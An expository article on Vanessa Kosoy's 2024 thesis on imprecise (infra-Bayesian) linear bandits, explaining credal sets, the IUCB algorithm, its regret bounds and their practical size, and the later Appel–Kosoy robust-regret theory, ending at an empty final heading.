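# Vanessa Kosoy's 2024 paper on linear infra-Bayesian bandits and the progress of the learning-theoretic agenda

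## Bandits, regret and the problem infra-Bayesianism was built to solve

Vanessa Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), proves upper limits on how much an agent that learns by trial and error loses when its hypotheses leave part of the world's behaviour open. Such hypotheses are the central idea of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020. The theory belongs to the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's programme to develop a mathematical theory of learning agents that could be used to prove that an AI system will do what its designers want. Because the programme depends on proving theorems, the thesis is a natural test of it.

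### Bandits and regret

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, or "arms" (the name comes from slot machines). On each of N rounds, an agent picks an arm and sees the reward, and nothing carries over to the next round except what the agent has learned. A policy is a rule that takes the history of arms and rewards and returns the next arm. The agent learns only about the arms it pulls, so it may miss the best arm if it never tries it, but trying a poor arm reduces its total reward.

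Expected regret measures how well a policy handles this. Write $\mu^*$ for the average reward of the best arm and $r_n$ for the reward the agent gets on round n. Then

$$\text{regret}(N) = N\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\right],$$

the shortfall against someone who knew the best arm from the start. An agent that never learns loses a fixed amount per round, so its regret grows in proportion to N. If regret grows only like $\sqrt{N}$, the average loss per round is $\sqrt{N}/N = 1/\sqrt{N}$, which shrinks to nothing.

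The classical algorithm that achieves this is UCB ("upper confidence bound"). It tracks the average reward of each arm, adds a margin that is wide for arms with few pulls and narrow for arms with many, and pulls the arm with the highest total. An arm can therefore be chosen either because it has done well or because there is little data on it. For a finite set A of arms, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* quotes the guarantee that regret is at most $8\sqrt{|A|N\ln N} + 3|A|$ after N rounds. With ten arms and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.77 per round after ten thousand rounds, which is too weak to be much use. It falls to 0.094 after a million rounds and 0.011 after a hundred million.

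The square root comes from the difficulty of telling similar arms apart. Suppose two arms differ in average reward by a small gap Δ. Telling them apart takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ pulls, and half of those pulls lose Δ each, so the agent loses roughly $1/\Delta$ in the process. An agent that never tells them apart loses at most $\Delta N$. The worst gap is $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{N}$, where these two losses are equal and the agent loses about $\sqrt{N}$ whatever it does.

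The UCB guarantee gets worse with every extra arm and becomes useless when there are infinitely many. To avoid this, Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008), in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback*, treated each arm as a vector in a D-dimensional space and assumed that the average loss is a linear function of the vector. Pulling one arm then gives information about all the others. The regret is of order $D\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on the number of arms. For example, if each arm is a combination of twenty yes-or-no decisions, there are more than a million arms but only twenty dimensions. Their lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{N}$ growth in general, although some special cases allow it. The algorithm with the best regret can be computationally intractable, and their efficient variant for arms filling a polytope has regret larger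 by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$. Kosoy's thesis generalises this linear theory.

This is a theory of *stochastic* bandits, in which each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards and every pull is an independent draw from it. *Adversarial* bandits drop that assumption. Before each round, an opponent who knows all the agent's earlier choices sets the reward of every arm however it likes, and the agent then chooses an arm without seeing those rewards. Regret is usually measured against the best single arm in hindsight. Because the opponent has so much freedom, the regret bounds require either a limited number of arms or a reward that depends on the arm in some regular way, such as linearly.

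Many problems fit neither description. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025), the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* version of the thesis, gives the example of a program that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Traffic depends on events around town, and drivers change their habits in response to earlier settings, so the days are not independent draws from a distribution. There are infinitely many possible settings, and a small change in one may produce a very different traffic pattern, so the adversarial bounds do not apply either. Kosoy takes a middle course in which an adversary chooses the distribution of outcomes, but only from a set associated with the chosen arm.

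### A learner smaller than its world

The stochastic bounds assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. The linear bound, for example, holds if rewards are linear on average. For a Bayesian learner, which assigns prior probabilities to hypotheses and updates them on evidence, realizability means that the true environment has a prior probability above zero. A classical theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then ensures that the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the course of action it follows. The theorem does not apply if the true environment's prior probability is zero.

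Sometimes this does little harm. Brittany Gelb's introduction to the subject, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes a learner that assumes it is watching a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Its probability for heads on the next flip is (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). If the sequence in fact alternates strictly between heads and tails, this probability approaches one half, which is wrong but tolerable. The error is worse if the runs double in length, with one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. However much data the learner has seen, at the end of each long run it gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just come up, and that side will not appear once in the next run, which is twice as long.

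In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argued that an agent can't escape this problem by enlarging its prior to cover everything. An agent has to calculate with its hypotheses, so each of them must be simpler than the agent. The world contains the agent and other agents, so it is more complex than any of them. A Bayesian agent therefore holds, with probability one, "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", and that belief is false. Self-prediction illustrates the difficulty, because an agent given a complete forecast of its own behaviour can read it and do the opposite.

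A reader of Gelb's post objected that learning does not always require simulation. Suppose an unknown function takes a graph and returns either the size of the largest fully connected group of vertices or the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Both are infeasible to compute on large graphs. Yet a single query can identify the function, because for a graph with every possible edge the first answer is the number of vertices and the second is 1. Kosoy granted the example but called it contrived, and replied that rescuing realizability would take a class of hypotheses that people can write down in practice, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. Such a class is hard to imagine, though this is a plausibility argument and not a proof.

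Learning theory's older fallback is to settle for the hypothesis closest to the truth. This works well for prediction from data, but there are far fewer results for reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect what it encounters next. As Kosoy explains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a survey of her programme, the regret bounds in those results also contain a term proportional to both time and the distance between the truth and the hypotheses, so an agent whose best hypothesis is poor may keep accumulating regret at a steady rate.

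### Credal sets and the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism starts from the idea that an agent may know something true about the world without knowing everything. For example, an agent might observe an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern it could compute. "The even-numbered bits are 0" is a simple and useful hypothesis, but because it leaves the odd-numbered bits open, it corresponds to the set of *all* probability distributions under which the even-numbered bits are 0, rather than to a single distribution. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked why a Bayesian could not average over that set. The average would be a single distribution with definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits, and those predictions may be badly wrong.

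A closed, convex set of probability distributions used in this way is called a credal set. Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* traces the term "credal set" to the philosopher Isaac Levi, and compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one of the distributions.

The standard illustration, which *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* also uses, comes from Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns contain red and black balls. Half the balls in the known urn are red. In the other urn, the share of red balls is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, with no reason to favour one value over another. A bet pays 100 dollars if a red ball is drawn, so its expected value is 50 dollars with the known urn and between 40 and 60 dollars with the other. The maximin rule picks the option with the highest worst-case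 expected value, which is the known urn, because 50 dollars is more than 40.

A bet on black from the uncertain urn is also worth 40 dollars, since the share of black balls could be as low as 0.4. So the agent prefers the known urn whichever colour it bets on. No single probability can explain this, because preferring the known urn for red means putting the chance of red in the uncertain urn below one half, and preferring it for black means putting that chance above one half. Many people choose this way. Hedging also has value here, unlike in ordinary expected-value reasoning. Staking half on red and half on black in the uncertain urn returns 50 dollars for certain, more than the 40 that either bet is worth alone.

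Maximin is only one of the decision rules an agent can use with credal sets. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares it with several others, including an optimistic rule that would value the uncertain bet at 60 dollars. The advantage of maximin here is that it gives a guarantee. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected reward cannot fall below the value it calculated. But maximin is cautious, so the agent passes up 10 dollars when the uncertain urn happens to be 60 per cent red.

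That caution helps when something in the environment can outthink the agent. In an example of Gelb's, a strong predictor, Omega, asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Bob may decline to bet, or bet on his answer and win 1.10 dollars if right and lose 1 dollar if wrong. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes his answers don't affect which question Omega asks, so he values the bet at 5 cents. But Omega foresees both the true answers and Bob's, and picks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right on both questions a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, who has a credal set covering every way Omega might pick, finds that any bet has a negative worst case, and declines. Bob could avoid the loss by no longer assuming that his answers don't affect the question, but *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism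 for AI Alignment* points out that he would then have to believe in an odd causal structure.

### What infra-Bayesianism adds, and what the agenda wants from it

Credal sets and maximin were familiar in economics and statistics well before 2020. Kosoy told AXRP that the main novelty was to connect them with reinforcement learning, where updating causes a difficulty. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the founding post by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa Kosoy, illustrates the difficulty with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin and says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails, and when the coin shows heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best plan in advance is to say "tails" every time, which guarantees an expected reward of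 at least 0.5 in either environment. Switching to "heads" when the coin shows heads would guarantee only 0.25. Yet once the coin has come up heads, an agent that simply updates each distribution finds that either word might earn 0, so it has no reason to keep to the plan. Appel and Kosoy solve this by storing, with each distribution, the expected reward from the branches that did not happen. Kosoy has since described the resulting update rule as equivalent to one by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in different mathematical language.

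The theory also covers environments that contain a predictor of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis allows any prediction, but assigns infinite reward whenever the prediction is false. A false prediction is then never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor will be right and takes only the closed box. The 2024 thesis doesn't use this construction. Its hypotheses assign an ordinary credal set to each arm, and these sets don't depend on earlier rounds, so the thesis tests the theory's foundation rather than its more ambitious applications.

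*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states the larger aim as a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, one could build a model in which a given AI design provably pursues its user's values, much as cryptographers prove a protocol secure. The proof would apply to the real system only if the model's assumptions held there, so the remaining question would be whether they do. Kosoy prefers this to a chain of rules of thumb, any of which may rest on an unstated assumption.

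Regret bounds matter because a Bayes-optimal policy is optimal only on average over possible worlds, while an AI system will run in one actual world. A regret bound holds for each hypothesis in the class separately, and it includes a rate of learning. If a safety scheme depends on an AI learning what people value, its designers can use the rate to judge whether the learning takes a practical amount of time. Such bounds are impossible in general when the environment contains "traps", Kosoy's word for mistakes that nobody can undo. If one of two doors leads to permanent ruin and nothing marks which, no policy does well in both cases. Bandits have no traps because every round starts afresh, so they are the easiest place to begin. In the 2021 interview, Kosoy expected the first paper on the theory to prove regret bounds in some basic setting, and named infra-Bayesian bandits as a candidate. By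 April 2023 she listed the bandit analysis among her results, though the paper had not yet appeared, and the thesis followed in May 2024.

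## What the 2024 paper proves, and under which assumptions

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, each arm x has a fixed but unknown credal set H(x) in place of the single distribution of a stochastic bandit. In each round, the agent pulls an arm, and an adversary picks any distribution in that arm's set, possibly based on everything that has happened so far. The agent then sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution. Kosoy intends the adversary mainly as a metaphor for the parts of the world that are too hard to model. The outcome can contain more information than the reward, which the agent computes from the arm and the outcome using a known function r(x, y).

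A hypothesis H assigns a credal set to every arm. The agent knows the class of possible hypotheses but not which one is true. Its robust regret after N rounds is

$$\text{regret}_H(N) = N\max_{x}\min_{\zeta\in H(x)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\zeta}[r(x,y)]-\min_{\nu}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r(x_n,y_n)\right].$$

The first term is the reward an agent could guarantee by maximin if it knew the credal sets. The second term is the learning agent's expected total reward against the most damaging strategy ν that stays within the credal sets. If every credal set contains one distribution, the definition reduces to the ordinary regret of a stochastic bandit.

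This standard is weaker than the one for adversarial bandits, which compares the agent with the best single arm in hindsight. In the paper's setting, the adversary responds only to the arm the agent pulls, so there is no fact about what reward another arm would have given. In Ellsberg's example, an agent that always bets on the known urn has zero robust regret, even if the other urn turns out to be 60 per cent red.

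The journal version of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* works out the traffic-light problem for a town with three roads. One road runs from a residential district to the beach, another from the same district to the cinema, and a third crosses both, so there are two sets of lights. An arm is a choice of four durations, one for each state of each set of lights. The outcome is the number of trips on each road, and the reward is minus the time drivers spend waiting at red lights. Traffic on the crossing road and the total number of leisure trips each have a fixed, unknown average, but residents divide the leisure trips between the beach and the cinema according to the weather, the films showing and the light settings. A hypothesis therefore specifies two averages, and its credal sets contain every distribution with those averages.

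A stochastic bandit cannot model this problem because the division of leisure trips has no fixed distribution. The adversarial bounds fail because the durations are continuous and drivers may change their behaviour abruptly when a light stays red beyond some threshold. The imprecise model leaves the division of trips unspecified, and the agent learns only the two averages. Once it knows them, it gets the best guarantee by setting both crossings alike, because in the worst case all the leisure traffic goes to the slower crossing.

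### The four assumptions

No algorithm can learn an arbitrary assignment of credal sets to infinitely many arms, so Kosoy restricts the hypotheses and the reward. She first assumes that whether a distribution belongs to a credal set depends only on its expected outcome. A hypothesis can still constrain the variance of the reward, because an outcome can include the square of the reward as well as the reward.

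She also assumes that the credal sets are affine, meaning that linear equations determine which average outcomes are possible. The two averages in the traffic example are equations of this kind. The theorem doesn't cover Ellsberg's uncertain urn, the standard illustration of a credal set, because "between 40 and 60 per cent red" is a pair of inequalities. With only two colours to observe, an affine credal set must either fix the share of red exactly or leave it unrestricted. Kosoy says she made this assumption only because it makes the upper bound much easier to derive.

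The third assumption is that the reward is convex and 1-Lipschitz in the outcome. 1-Lipschitz means that the reward changes by no more than the distance the outcome moves. Convexity means that the reward for an average outcome is never higher than the average of the rewards, so an agent that looks only at the average outcome will not overestimate its average reward. A reward that is linear in the outcome, as in the traffic example, is convex. If a reward is not convex, one can replace it with a convex reward that has the same worst-case values, but the new reward may be steeper, which weakens the bound, or may not be Lipschitz at all.

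Finally, the hypotheses must have a linear structure. Each one corresponds to a vector θ in a space of dimension $D_Z$, and the possible average outcomes y for arm x are the solutions of

$$F(x,\theta,y)=0,$$

where F is linear in θ and linear in y. The number of independent equations is $D_W$, which is two in the traffic example. F only has to be continuous in the arm, and the adversary can still make the outcomes jump from one arm to the next. Stochastic linear bandits are the special case in which the equations fix the average reward completely.

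The theorem also assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, so it still requires a form of realizability. But a true hypothesis only has to be right about the averages it specifies. For example, the traffic model can be true without explaining why people go to the beach.

### How IUCB learns

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise upper confidence bound"), adapts the optimism of UCB to credal sets:

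1. Start with a confidence set that contains every hypothesis.
2. Find the hypothesis in the set that promises the highest guaranteed reward, and select its best arm.
3. Pull that arm repeatedly and track the average outcome, until the average is informative enough to narrow the set substantially.
4. Discard the hypotheses that fit the average poorly, and return to step 2.

Repeating an arm is useful even though the adversary can change the distribution on every pull. Every distribution it may choose has a mean that satisfies the same equations, so the average of the observed outcomes after τ pulls satisfies them up to an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\tau}$.

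The algorithm measures how far each hypothesis is from the nearest vector that fits the observed average exactly. It keeps pulling the arm until some hypothesis in the confidence set is at least $2(D_Z+1)\eta/\sqrt{\tau}$ away. It then discards every hypothesis further away than $\eta/\sqrt{\tau}$, which narrows the set by a factor of at least $2(D_Z+1)$ in some direction. The margin η must be large enough to keep the true hypothesis in the set with high probability.

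Optimism keeps the regret low for much the same reason as in UCB. As long as the true hypothesis is in the confidence set, the agent can guarantee at least as much reward under the optimistic hypothesis as under the true one. If the outcomes fit the optimistic hypothesis, the agent earns roughly the reward guaranteed under that hypothesis, or more. If they don't, the agent may lose reward, but it also learns that the hypothesis is wrong.

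Kosoy bounds the number of cycles that can add substantially to the regret. She shows that a narrowing of this size removes at least $1/e^2$ (about 13.5 per cent) of the confidence set's volume. Once the set is very thin in one direction, she applies the argument again to the remaining dimensions. The resulting bound is of order $D_Z^2$, up to a logarithmic factor.

### The regret bound and its geometry

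The main theorem states that, whichever hypothesis in the class is true,

$$\text{regret}(N)=\tilde{O}\left(\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{N}+D_Z^2C\right).$$

The tilde hides logarithmic factors, and C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. The bound grows with N at the same rate as for classical bandits. The number of arms does not appear in the bound, because IUCB only pulls arms that are optimal under some hypothesis. The thesis also proves that regret grows only logarithmically in N when a suitably defined gap between the best arm and the alternatives is positive.

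The parameters S and R have no counterpart in the classical bounds. Kosoy calls S the "generalized sine". In a simple example, the outcome space is a disc and a hypothesis restricts the average outcome to a line across it, so the possible averages are the segment of the line inside the disc. For points on the line outside the disc, the smallest ratio of distance from the disc to distance from this segment is the sine of the angle at which the line meets the disc's edge. The sine is 1 if the line passes through the centre, 0.8 if it passes the centre at 0.6 of the radius, and only 0.14 at 0.99 of the radius. S is the lowest such value over all arms and hypotheses.

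A shallow angle makes learning harder because an average outcome can be very close to the line but far from every possible average. The distance to the inner segment can be up to $1+1/S$ times the distance to the line, so a small error in the equations can cause a large error in the reward the agent expects. Many natural hypotheses avoid this problem. If a hypothesis fixes the probability of one event, or the conditional probability of one event given another, then S = 1. If it fixes the probabilities of m logically independent events, S is at least 1/m.

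R is the length of the longest hypothesis vector, in a norm that depends on the problem. If an average outcome misses the true equations by a distance d, the true hypothesis is within Rd of a vector that fits the average exactly. A large R therefore requires a wide margin η, so the algorithm discards false hypotheses more slowly. Rescaling the hypothesis vectors can change R without changing their predictions, so the tightest bound comes from the scaling that makes R smallest. When the equations fix the average outcome completely, a suitable representation has R at most 2.

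The thesis gives lower bounds showing that, for some families of bandits, no power-law bound can hold if it leaves out S or R. Theorem 7.2 also rules out a comparable guarantee for half-spaces, which are credal sets defined by an inequality on the average outcome. Half-spaces are convex but not affine.

A simple case shows the difficulty with inequalities. Let every arm x and every hypothesis θ be a vector of length 1 in D dimensions, and suppose that arm x pays *at least* $x\cdot\theta$ on average, with rewards between −1 and 1. The best arm is θ itself, which guarantees a reward of 1. But the adversary can pay exactly 0.5 for every arm at least 60 degrees away from θ. Those arms all pay the same, so the agent has to search blindly for an arm within 60 degrees of θ. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one direction in 250,000 is that close, and the share shrinks exponentially as D grows. If each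 arm's average payment were *equal* to $x\cdot\theta$, the agent could estimate θ from D well-chosen arms. Kosoy assumed affine credal sets for convenience, but simply replacing the equations with inequalities can make learning infeasible.

### The bound in numbers

In the journal version of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy calculates the parameters for a medical example. Each month, a doctor chooses doses of several drugs for a patient who may have symptoms A, B and C. The probability of A follows a known formula with one unknown constant that depends on the patient. The probability of C follows similar formulas, with a separate constant for each of the four combinations of A and B. Symptom B may depend on the patient's history in ways nobody understands, so the hypotheses don't constrain it. The doctor wants the best treatment under worst-case assumptions about B.

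The problem has five unknown constants. Each takes up two dimensions of the hypothesis space and contributes one equation, so $D_Z=10$ and $D_W=5$. Kosoy shows that $S=1$ and that $R$ is at most 12. The journal's theorem leaves some constants unspecified, but Theorem 6.2 of the thesis allows a numerical calculation for a problem with finitely many outcomes. This problem has eight outcomes, one for each combination of symptoms.

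Suppose that rewards range from −1 to 1. Regret can then never exceed 2N, so the theorem tells the doctor nothing until its bound falls below 2N. Kosoy gives no figure for when this happens. Substituting R = 12 and the other values into the theorem, with its own settings for the margin η and a second free parameter λ, gives about $1.7\times10^{13}$ rounds. Choosing both parameters as favourably as possible reduces this to about $2\times10^{12}$ rounds. Most of the bound comes from the term

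$$8\eta\left(\frac{1}{S}+1\right)D_Z(D_Z+1)\sqrt{\gamma\ln\left(\frac{D_ZR}{\lambda}\right)N},$$

where γ is about 6.9. With η near 137 and λ near $1/\sqrt{N}$, this is roughly 2.75 million times $\sqrt{N}$, which drops below 2N when $\sqrt{N}$ reaches about 1.4 million. At one prescription a month, even the lower figure corresponds to about 170 billion years.

These numbers measure the proved bound, not the algorithm's likely performance. The bound has to hold for every patient and every possible behaviour of symptom B, and the proof adds up the worst case at each step. IUCB might find a good treatment far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that, and what it does guarantee for this small problem has no practical value.

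### Two versions and their limits

The journal version, published in July 2025, is shorter than the thesis. It leaves out the logarithmic bound and the proofs of the lower bounds, but adds a bound on the regret that holds with high probability, at least 1 − δ. Such a bound is useful because expected regret can be low even when there is a small chance of a very large loss. The bound's main term grows with $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$, which is only about 3.7 when δ is one in a million.

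Both versions concern bandits, so a treatment that permanently changed how the patient responds to drugs would not fit the model. Kosoy proposes an extension to reinforcement learning. Tian and colleagues had already proved a bound for games with a state that carries over, but their bound gets worse as the number of actions grows.

The bound's dependence on dimension can also be improved. For an ordinary linear bandit in D dimensions, Kosoy's theorem gives regret of order $D^2\sqrt{N}$, while the algorithm of Dani and colleagues achieves $D\sqrt{N}$. In the patient example, removing one factor of ten from the bound would reduce the number of rounds about a hundredfold. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) later reduced the dependence on dimension from quadratic to linear. Kosoy doesn't know whether the bound has to depend on $D_W$ at all, and the upper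 and lower bounds still differ in their powers of the other parameters.

Kosoy counts rounds in her analysis and ignores computing time. IUCB has to search its confidence set for the most optimistic hypothesis in every cycle, and she does not show that this can be done efficiently. In a later comment on her announcement of the thesis, *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* (2024), she confirmed that there was still no efficient algorithm for the robust problem. She thought this was probably because nobody had got around to finding one, rather than because the problem was very difficult.

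The credal sets in the thesis are "crisp", meaning they are ordinary sets of probability distributions. The full theory allows more general objects, including those Appel and Kosoy use to track rewards from branches that did not happen. Kosoy lists the extension to these objects as an open question. The thesis also uses no prior over hypotheses, since the bound covers the worst case across the whole class. She therefore put "imprecise" in the title instead of "infra-Bayesian", explaining that the result is not Bayesian in any non-trivial sense.

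A footnote to the announcement suggested that S might become unnecessary for one of the more general kinds of hypothesis. The idea depended on the order of two operations used to construct that kind of hypothesis. When a reader asked for an example in which the order made a difference, Kosoy replied that the footnote was "just flat wrong" because the order doesn't matter. She proposed a different construction that might work, but gave no proof.

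## The case that infra-Bayesianism now yields learning guarantees

When Kosoy posted the thesis in May 2024, she wrote that it made her more confident that infra-Bayesianism is viable. She also valued the features with no classical counterpart, such as the parameters S and R and the better behaviour of affine credal sets. The finding that S = 1 for a conditional probability suits the theory's purpose well, because it lets an agent use hypotheses that make predictions in some circumstances and none in others without a penalty from S.

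Kosoy discussed the thesis again in a comment on *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, which she must have written in July 2025 or later because it mentions the journal version. She called the thesis, with one exception, the first attempt at non-trivial regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learning, and a "toy-model test" of whether the theory runs into statistical intractability. An adversary with enough freedom could force the agent to collect an exponential amount of data. This happens with half-spaces, but the thesis shows that it doesn't with affine credal sets and a linear structure. Kosoy left open whether linear models will belong in the final theory of learning. The favourable case therefore depends heavily on what other results exist and whether they go beyond the linear setting.

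### An earlier bound from game theory

The exception is a result by Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*. They studied games played in repeated episodes, in which an agent and an opponent move through states. The agent sees the states and its own rewards but not the opponent's moves. It can't learn the full rules however long it plays, because it never knows which of the opponent's moves led to which state.

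Tian and colleagues studied learning among several agents, but Kosoy reads their result as one about imprecise hypotheses because the opponent's possible moves define a credal set over what happens next. The agent's regret against the maximin value of the game grows at most like $N^{2/3}$ over N episodes, up to logarithmic factors. At that rate, cutting the average regret to a tenth takes a thousand times as many episodes, compared with a hundred times for $\sqrt{N}$. The algorithm is computationally efficient, and the bound doesn't depend on how many moves the opponent has.

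Tian and colleagues also showed why a stronger standard, regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight, would fail. The problem can be illustrated with a combination lock that has 40 binary digits. The agent gets the high reward only if it enters every digit correctly. The combination never changes, but the opponent randomises the states the agent passes through, so the agent can't learn from them which digits were right. Under the stronger standard, any algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes until that number is of the order of $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. Robust regret avoids this problem because it compares the agent's reward only with what it could guarantee against the worst opponent. There is therefore a reason beyond convenience to use the weaker standard in Kosoy's thesis, at least once the theory moves beyond bandits.

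A robust learning guarantee for a setting with states thus existed before the thesis. Kosoy's bound grows more slowly and allows infinitely many arms, but it covers only bandits, so neither result implies the other.

### A general theory of robust regret

In their 2025 paper, Appel and Kosoy combine both settings in one framework. An "arm" can be a policy for an episode, and the outcome can be everything that happens during that episode, so the framework includes reinforcement learning in repeated episodes.

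Their main tool is the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 to measure how hard it is to learn to act well with ordinary, single-distribution hypotheses. Suppose the agent currently predicts an outcome distribution $\hat M(x)$ for each arm x, and chooses arms with probabilities p. Some hypotheses M will agree so closely with these predictions, on the arms the agent is likely to pull, that the outcomes barely help to tell them apart. The coefficient is the most the agent can lose per round if one of those hypotheses is true, assuming it chooses p as well as possible:

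$$\text{dec}_\varepsilon(\hat M)=\min_p\max_M\left\{\max_x r_M(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r_M(x)]\;:\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[d^2(\hat M(x),M(x))\right]\le\varepsilon^2\right\}.$$

$r_M(x)$ is the expected reward of arm x under M, and d is the Hellinger distance, which measures how easily two distributions can be told apart from samples.

For example, suppose the agent predicts that arms A and B each pay 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. An alternative hypothesis is that B pays 1 with probability 0.5 + g. If the agent only pulls A, it gets no evidence about B, so g could be large. If it pulls both arms equally often, the alternative stays within the limit only when g is at most about 2ε. The agent then loses g/2 per round on average, which is at most about ε. Over N rounds, the relevant ε is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ when prediction is easy, so the total loss is of order $\sqrt{N}$.

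Credal sets require a different notion of closeness. If the hypothesis is that an arm has an average reward of at least 0.7, outcomes that average 0.8 can't refute it. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure the distance from the agent's prediction to the nearest distribution in the hypothesis's credal set, and compare the reward that the hypothesis guarantees with the reward the agent expects from its own prediction. They also replace the sharp limit at ε with a gradual one, because the classical method gave them no guarantee for hypotheses beyond the limit. A hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance can still count with half its weight. They call the result the "fuzzy" decision-estimation coefficient.

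The agent also needs to make predictions, and it is no longer enough for them to be consistent with the true hypothesis. If the example arm's reward is really 0.8 and the agent keeps predicting 0.9, its predictions are consistent with "at least 0.7" but always too high. Appel and Kosoy's solution resembles a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that gains wealth if it is true and the market's forecasts fall outside its credal set. An extra, pessimistic bettor gains wealth when rewards fall short of the forecast. The algorithm sets each forecast so that the bettors' total wealth cannot grow. Persistent errors of either kind would give one bettor more than the market's total wealth, which is impossible. With a million hypotheses and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the total squared error is at most about 19, however many rounds there are.

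The market idea draws on Garrabrant induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them. Kosoy regards the connection between the two theories as a sign that the research is on the right path, though the theorems are stronger evidence.

Appel and Kosoy prove that if the fuzzy coefficient of a class of hypotheses shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can predict well enough, then its regret grows no faster than $N^q$ for some q below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve this. The result covers much more than linear models, so it answers the worry about intractability better than the thesis does.

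The upper and lower bounds are further apart than in the classical theory, where they nearly match. For instance, if the fuzzy coefficient shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the bounds place the regret between $N^{1/2}$ and $N^{3/4}$, even if we ignore the difficulty of prediction. If it shrinks like $\varepsilon$, the upper bound is $N^{1/2}$ and the lower bound doesn't apply.

A robust guarantee can also be less pessimistic than it sounds, because several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose an urn always contains 60 per cent red balls, and the agent's hypotheses include both "at least 40 per cent red" and "at least 55 per cent red". If a bet on red pays 100 dollars when a red ball is drawn, low regret under both hypotheses means that the agent must eventually average close to 55 dollars or more per bet, since the second hypothesis guarantees that much.

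### Which open questions the theory answers

For the linear bandits of the thesis, the 2025 theory gives regret of order

$$\left(\frac{1}{S}+1\right)R\,D_Z\sqrt{D_WN},$$

up to logarithmic factors. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy had asked for a natural way to match the classical dependence on dimension for ordinary linear bandits. The new bound does so when the sets of arms and outcomes are finite, and the sizes of those sets do not enter it. Her questions about $D_W$ and the gap between the upper and lower bounds remain open.

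The improvement doesn't yet help with small problems. For the patient example, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Appel and Kosoy's theorems give a bound of roughly 1.6 million times $\sqrt{N}$. This bound becomes informative after about $2.6\times10^{12}$ rounds, which is no better than the thesis's bound at its most favourable. With only ten dimensions, the constants and logarithmic factors in the new bound cancel the gain. The advantage would appear in problems with many more dimensions.

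Kosoy had also proposed extending the theory to reinforcement learning. For episodes with h steps, s states and a actions, Appel and Kosoy prove regret of order $h\sqrt{s^3aN}$ over N episodes. Tian and colleagues had earlier proved a bound of order $h^2(saN^2)^{1/3}$, but one factor of h there comes from a different assumption about the size of the rewards. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when N exceeds $s^7a$, which is a hundred million episodes for ten states and ten actions.

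The proof replaces each hypothesis with a simpler one whose only prediction in each state is a single inequality about one recommended action. The resulting credal sets are half-spaces, which can make learning infeasible in bandits. Learning is feasible here because the numbers of states and actions are finite and the regret bound is allowed to grow with both. This dependence also means that the result only partly answers Kosoy's question. She wanted bounds that depend on the dimension of the hypotheses, so that they could apply to environments with far too many states to list.

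Her request for bounds on hypotheses without a linear structure has a more general answer. Researchers can now derive a regret bound for a new hypothesis class by bounding its fuzzy coefficient and its prediction error. They must still work out both bounds for each class, and the result may not be useful.

In their 2025 paper, Appel and Kosoy give no efficient algorithm for either problem, whereas Tian and colleagues have an efficient algorithm that learns more slowly. No one yet knows whether an efficient algorithm can achieve $\sqrt{N}$ regret in the reinforcement learning problem. The theory also covers only crisp credal sets, so it doesn't settle how to learn with the more general hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism.

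### From bandits to decision processes

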